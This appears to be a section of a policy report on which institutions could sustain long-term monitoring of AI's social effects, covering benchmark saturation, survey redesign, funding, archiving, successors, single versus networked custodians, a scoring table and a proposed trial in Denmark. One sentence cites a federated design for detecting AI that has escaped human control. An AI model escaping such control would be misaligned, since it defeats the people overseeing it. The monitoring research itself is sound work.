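FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics test, reached its limit in little more than a year. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent and Epoch declared the test saturated, according to QbitAI, a Chinese technology publication. Epoch had corrected the problems and reduced their number from 50 to 43, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections could not plausibly explain such a rise. Later models can barely improve on that score, so a chart of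 the results would stay nearly flat even if their mathematical ability doubled.

Indicators of social effects can reach a ceiling too. Once 95 percent of firms use AI, that percentage will show almost nothing about further change. Long before then, a monitor should start measuring how much work firms do with AI, so that the two series overlap for several years.

METR has already replaced its set of tasks once, and did it carefully. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares results from the old and new tasks for models released since 2023. Both versions show the time horizon doubling every 196 days since 2019. Part of that agreement is automatic, because the new trend reuses the old estimates for the three earliest models.

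*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum discussion, suggests that METR's time-horizon measure may at some point not be worth maintaining in its original form. Possible replacements include using AI to judge how difficult tasks are and observing how people use AI in real work. Many of these would not produce a figure in hours of human work, so METR would need to run them alongside the time-horizon measure while that measure still gives usable results.

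### When to change a measure

The strongest reason to change an indicator is that it misses much of what it should measure. The Census Bureau's original question covered only AI use in production, but firms mostly use AI elsewhere. The Bureau was right to broaden the question, but it should not have switched every panel at once. A new official name for the same technology is a much weaker reason to change an indicator, because the change adds no information and makes old and new answers harder to compare.

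Keeping every old question would also be a mistake, because each one takes respondents' time and a longer form may lower a response rate that is already around 10 percent. A monitor could keep perhaps five core questions fixed for ten years, change the others as products change, and retire a core question only after asking it alongside its replacement for a while.

How long the old and new versions of a survey should overlap depends on the indicator. Before the government redesigned the household employment survey in January 1994, it tested the new version on a separate sample of about 12,000 households for 18 months. That may be too long for a survey of chatbot use, but its organizers could run both versions for a year and then keep the old one for a small random group.

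### Money, archives and a successor

A monitor needs funding for several years at a time, because a data series is of little use until it has a few years of results. FedScoop reports in *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* that the BLS plans to add questions about AI to its survey of how Americans spend their time. The survey would connect people's use of AI with a diary of their day, which no other federal survey does. But the questions are due to run for only two years from January 2027, which would provide a useful baseline without showing much of a trend.

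Money voted in advance can also keep a survey going through a shutdown. Congress already funds most medical care for veterans a year ahead, so their hospitals don't depend on the current year's budget. A monitor could be funded the same way, and automatic renewal of its last budget would protect it from disputes like the climate panel's. If it still had to suspend some work, it should give priority to surveys that rely on people's memories, because payroll and usage records can usually be collected later if the companies keep them.

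An independent archive should hold every published figure, questionnaire and description of the method, and record the date of each change. OTA's reports are still available even though the office has closed. Confidential survey answers can't go into a public archive, so the monitor would have to deposit them in a secure one that lets later researchers use them.

The archive should also include the computer code and the version of any AI model that classified the data. METR had kept its old results and its method, so it could recalculate those results after finding a mistake. A monitor that uses a company's AI model to sort news reports or conversations should also keep a sample that people have classified by hand. When the company withdraws the model, the monitor can test a replacement on the same sample.

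Finally, the monitor should name a successor while it is still operating well, and check that the successor can legally receive the data. If the Stanford lab closed, another university could copy its code but would need its own agreement with ADP. The Census Bureau could not simply hand firms' answers to a nonprofit, because it has promised to keep them confidential.

None of the candidates meets all these conditions. Statistical agencies come closest on permanence and archives. The Census Bureau publishes its questionnaires, weighting methods and past results, and marks missing rounds. But its funding can lapse, and it has changed its AI question twice without a period of asking both the old and new versions. The White House budget office's approval of the survey expires in May 2028, although renewal is usually routine.

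Britain's AI Security Institute is funded for several years, but it has run each of its social surveys only once, so it has not yet shown that it can maintain a series. The OECD has a permanent staff and is recalculating its older incident data with its new method, though it relied on a charity to help develop its incident monitor. METR has the best recent record of comparing old and new methods, but it depends mainly on donations. The Stanford team publishes monthly results and shares its code, but ADP controls the underlying records. The UN panel keeps no data series.

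None of these institutions appears to have named a successor to take over its AI data, though this would be the easiest condition to meet. Stanford and ADP, for example, could add a clause to their agreement that lets a second university continue the payroll series if the Stanford lab closes.

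## One custodian or several

Since no existing institution meets all of these conditions, governments could create a new one, divide the work among existing ones, or pay rival organizations to measure the same thing.

### A single new body

Mulgan, Malone and colleagues (2023) proposed a Global AI Observatory that would give governments the facts and analysis they need before they regulate AI. In an article for MIT Sloan, they said its first two tasks would be to set up a standard worldwide database of AI incidents and a registry of crucial AI systems. In Noema, Mulgan offered the UN's climate panel as a model.

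With a single custodian, a minister who wanted to know about entry-level hiring would have one office to call. That office could hold usage records, payroll data and incident reports under one set of definitions, and could move staff between subjects if, for example, fraud suddenly rose. It would also be clear who was responsible if a data series stopped.

The containment body that Bengio and other scientists called for in October 2026 would be a narrower version. According to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), it would also keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually publish it.

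Politics is the main obstacle. Carnegie Council's *Soft Law in International AI Governance* says that an observatory would ideally rest on a treaty, or at least a resolution, but could begin under non-binding agreements. The United States might not join even those. Dawn reported that Michael Kratsios, the head of its delegation at a summit in February 2026, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States did send officials to the UN's Global Dialogue in July, but only at working level, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide*. An observatory without American support would struggle to get records from most of the leading developers.

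The UN panel, created two years after the proposal, already does part of the observatory's job by synthesising research. A new body would therefore be most useful for collecting data, the part of the job that governments and companies are most likely to resist.

### A network

One argument for a network is that different organisations hold different parts of the evidence. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) sort this evidence into three kinds, which they want governments to link: which businesses and industries adopt AI, how people use the resulting products, and what happens to people and society. Their model is the US Food and Drug Administration, which combines data on whole populations with individual doctors' observations and can then add a warning to a drug or withdraw it.

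They would gather some of the data by agreement and some by law. They suggest a regular supply of figures on AI use, similar to the combined figures that Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) already receives from payment companies. But they warn that voluntary supply depends on goodwill, so the data may come mostly from the companies friendliest to government. Their paper does not say which institution should do which job. The network arrangement would give each job to whichever existing body does it best.

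Bollinger and colleagues also favour a federated design, in their case for detecting AI that has escaped human control. They argue that no single institution will see all the relevant data. As a precedent, they cite the monitoring of armed conflicts, where many volunteers use methods agreed beforehand to work out where photographs were taken. A network can also use local knowledge, for example to test AI in many languages, which one office in Geneva would find hard to do. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the UN panel's November 2026 brief recommends that countries test AI in their own languages, because models perform worse and can be less safe in many African languages and Caribbean creoles.

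On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. WAM (2026), the Emirati news agency, reports that he did not assume one model would suit every country. He wanted comparable assessments, common terms and shared lessons from serious incidents, which is closer to a network than a single observatory.

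But his call is a weak basis for social monitoring. It does not name an institution to do the monitoring, and the elements it lists concern the safety of models, not their effects on work or mental health. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the summit's declaration as a political appeal without firm funding and finds no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

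A network would also have gaps in coverage where countries lack a capable institution. Rich countries have about 500 teams that respond to AI or other digital incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to UN figures in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

### Deliberate duplication

Climate science has a good example of rivals measuring the same thing. In 2010 the physicist Richard Muller, who doubted some of the work on global warming, started a new record of land temperatures, partly funded by a foundation of the oil and chemicals billionaire Charles Koch. His results closely matched the existing American and British records, which was more persuasive than another confirmation from the original teams. But the records shared many weather stations, so their agreement supported the calculations more than the temperature readings themselves.

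Economists studying young workers have had some of the same benefit by accident, because the dispute between the Stanford team and its critics exposed weaknesses that neither side had much reason to look for in its own work. Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund that would plan for this kind of checking by reserving money for repeat assessments.

Rival institutions also help when people disagree about whom to trust. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) describes AI risk as a problem for many actors with different interests, values and perceptions. If two such actors reach the same finding separately, supporters of either one will find it harder to dismiss. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report are not separate enough to serve this purpose well, because Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.

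### Tracing the hiring question through a network

Suppose a government wants to know whether firms that gave more work to AI hired fewer people under 25. The statistical office would first need usage records, preferably under a law that let it demand them. Stein and colleagues suggest asking for usage by industry, but industry totals are too coarse here, because one bank may use AI heavily while another barely uses it. The office would need monthly usage for each business customer.

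Companies other than the model's developer sometimes hold the information a monitor needs. When a Mistral model runs on Microsoft's servers, Microsoft processes the usage data, and the company that built the application knows more about its purpose. If a law firm uses AI through a legal research product, the model's developer may know about the product's maker but not the firm. If the developer reported everything it knew but the maker assumed the reporting law didn't apply to it, the law firm would appear in the data as a non-user.

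The statistical office would then match customers to its business register and payroll tax records. Some matches would fail, such as when a bank's head office buys AI for staff employed by six subsidiaries. Suppose the office matches 80,000 of 100,000 customers, and most of the other 20,000 are young firms that hire many graduates. The developers have handed over their lists and the office has matched what it can, so no one is responsible for finding the rest.

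A university team could check the result inside the office's secure system. An AI safety institute could advise on whether the usage figures were still comparable over time, since a new model might use ten times the computing power for the same task. But a grant that pays for the first check may not pay for later ones, and few journals would publish repeated checks. The monthly figures could still be labelled "independently checked" long after the checks had stopped.

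The office would publish the figure on a fixed date. If the university team found a flaw two days before that date, each side might expect the other to tell the public. A written rule could require the office to publish on time, with the objection printed beside the figure.

Finally, the OECD would put national results on a common basis, so that nobody compared Canadians aged 15 to 29 with Americans aged 22 to 25. The UN panel would interpret the remaining differences. Corrections could easily get lost at this stage. If the office corrected its March figure in June, the OECD's yearly table might keep the old figure until the following spring, and the panel might then quote it. To prevent this, the network could make one member responsible for the finished figure and for keeping a list of everyone who has used it.

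### Scoring the candidates

The scores below are illustrative, and reasonable people could disagree by a point on many of them. They run from 0 (fails the test) to 3 (passes it comfortably). Freedom from capture has two columns because a body can be protected from capture by companies but still vulnerable to capture by ministers. The scores for statistical agencies are based mainly on the American record, and those for safety institutes mainly on Britain's.

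| Candidate | Data access | Funding | Freedom from government | Freedom from companies and donors | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National statistical agencies | 2: can compel survey answers and link payrolls, but lack usage records | 2: regular public money, exposed to cuts and shutdowns | 1: a president dismissed one agency's head and changed another's wording | 3: need no gifts or favours from developers | 2: surveys last for decades, but the AI question broke twice |
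| AI safety institutes | 2: survey the public and see models early, the latter only by agreement | 3: public money for several years | 0: a minister can change the remit by announcement | 2: no known company funding, but a need for companies' cooperation | 1: each social survey has run once |
| OECD | 1: relies on members' figures and outside data | 2: members' dues, with gifts for some AI projects | 2: no member can change a definition alone, but one can block a change | 2: mostly members' money, with some from a charity | 2: long statistical record, but members do the collecting |
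| UN panel | 0: may only assess existing research | 1: gifts of undisclosed size | 2: governments appoint members but can't edit the text | 1: a private donor, and unpublished declarations of interest | 1: a UN mandate, but all members' terms end together |
| Universities and nonprofits | 2: payroll and company records, by agreement | 1: grants, sometimes mostly from one donor | 3: usually no minister approves subjects or findings | 1: depend on donors and on owners of data | 1: a lost grant or agreement can end a series |

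The next table adds up the scores, first with every column equal and then with one column counted twice.

| Candidate | Equal weights (out of 15) | Data access doubled (out of 18) | Freedom from government doubled (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National statistical agencies | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| OECD | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| AI safety institutes | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Universities and nonprofits | 8 | 10 | 11 |
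| UN panel | 5 | 5 | 7 |

If data access counts double, the statistical agencies' lead grows to two points, and the safety institutes and the universities tie with the OECD. If freedom from government counts double, three candidates tie for first place and the safety institutes drop to fourth.

The tie depends on which country's agency is being scored. The ONS might deserve 2 for freedom from government, since no minister has recently dismissed its head over a figure, but only 1 for continuity, since it suspended its main employment estimates. Its total would still be 10, but it would lead alone under all three weightings. Using two columns for capture also gives that test extra weight. Averaging the two would put the agencies on 8 out of 12, with the OECD and the safety institutes on 7.

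A more basic flaw in adding up scores is that a strength in one column can make up for a failure in another. The OECD ranks second under equal weights, even though it could not survey any employers if its members stopped doing so. No candidate scores 3 for data access, because none has a standing right to developers' usage records, and dividing the work among them would not create one.

### Coordination against concentration

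To compare the risks with invented numbers, suppose the hiring question involves five jobs and a network does each one properly in 95 percent of years. If failures are independent, the network completes all five in 77 percent of years. A single body has the same five jobs, but its director can see when one is going badly and move staff to it. If that raises each job's success rate to 99 percent, the body completes all five in 95 percent of years.

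Suppose there is also a 2 percent chance each year that a government closes or captures the single body. The chance of this happening within ten years is about 18 percent, and if it did, every indicator would be lost or compromised at once. For two rivals with the same risk, the chance that both are closed or captured within ten years is about 3 percent, but only if what threatens one doesn't threaten the other. The 2025 American shutdown interrupted surveys at two agencies because the same Congress funds both. Two universities that relied on ADP's payroll records would have a similar problem.

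Institutions in a network can also depend on the same small team without realising it. An expert told Bollinger and colleagues that many organisations rely on deepfake detection teams that are "hanging on by a thread". If such a team closed, a dozen institutions might discover that they had all depended on it.

Conflicting figures are the main drawback of having several monitors. Guterres warned in February 2026 that incompatible regional policies and technical standards would raise costs and weaken safety, according to Global Issues' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026). Incompatible statistics would also do harm, because a minister could quote whichever figure suited her. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that proposed reporting systems already differ, and even conflict, in their design and goals.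 A system that collects near misses so that engineers can learn from them will report far more incidents than one that counts injuries to decide who is liable.

Disagreement between monitors is useful only if they agreed beforehand on what to count. If two teams use the same definition of entry-level hiring and one finds a fall of 10 percent while the other finds none, at least one of them has made a mistake or has a bad sample, and both have a reason to look for the problem. In Argentina, independent estimates of inflation let the public see that the official figure was wrong. Without a rival, a captured monitor could have gone on publishing for years, and the public would have had no other estimate to compare with its figures.

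People can usually repair gaps and delays in a network if the underlying records survive. Losing a sole monitor is harder to reverse, particularly because of missed surveys, which nobody can run afterwards. That favours a network for most indicators, with one member responsible for each. Having a second member measure the same thing is worth the extra cost for a few figures that a government or a developer would badly want to change, such as entry-level hiring or emotional dependence on chatbots.

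### A trial lasting one year

A country with good employment records, such as Denmark, could test all three arrangements at once. One team inside the statistical office, standing in for a single custodian, would measure hiring of under-25s at firms that use AI and handle every step itself. A network of other institutions would measure the same thing, with separate bodies obtaining, linking, checking and publishing the data. Both would start from the same usage and payroll records and the same written definition, and neither would see the other's monthly figure before release. Comparing the two sets of results would show what duplication added.

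An outside auditor would secretly plant the same ten errors in the office's records and the network's. She might enter one payroll company's staff twice in April, or remove a large developer's customers in July. If the office caught six errors, the network seven, and the two together nine, using both would have caught two errors that the network alone missed. If together they caught only seven, the second measurement would have added little except cost. The auditor would also record how much each arrangement spent, how many figures came out late, and how often someone in the network waited for a colleague who didn't know the task was his.

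Both would use the same records, so the trial could not reveal mistakes already in them. The auditor could check for these by telephoning 1,000 employers and comparing their answers with the data. The trial would also reveal little about capture, because a minister is unlikely to pressure a statistician during a year when an auditor is watching.

The trial could still test whether one custodian could take over if another closed. In the tenth month, the auditor would order the statistical office's team, without warning, to stop work and hand its files to the network. If the network could continue the office's series by the next release date, the files would be good enough for a successor. If it needed until spring, the files would not be good enough, but the office's staff would still be available to explain them.
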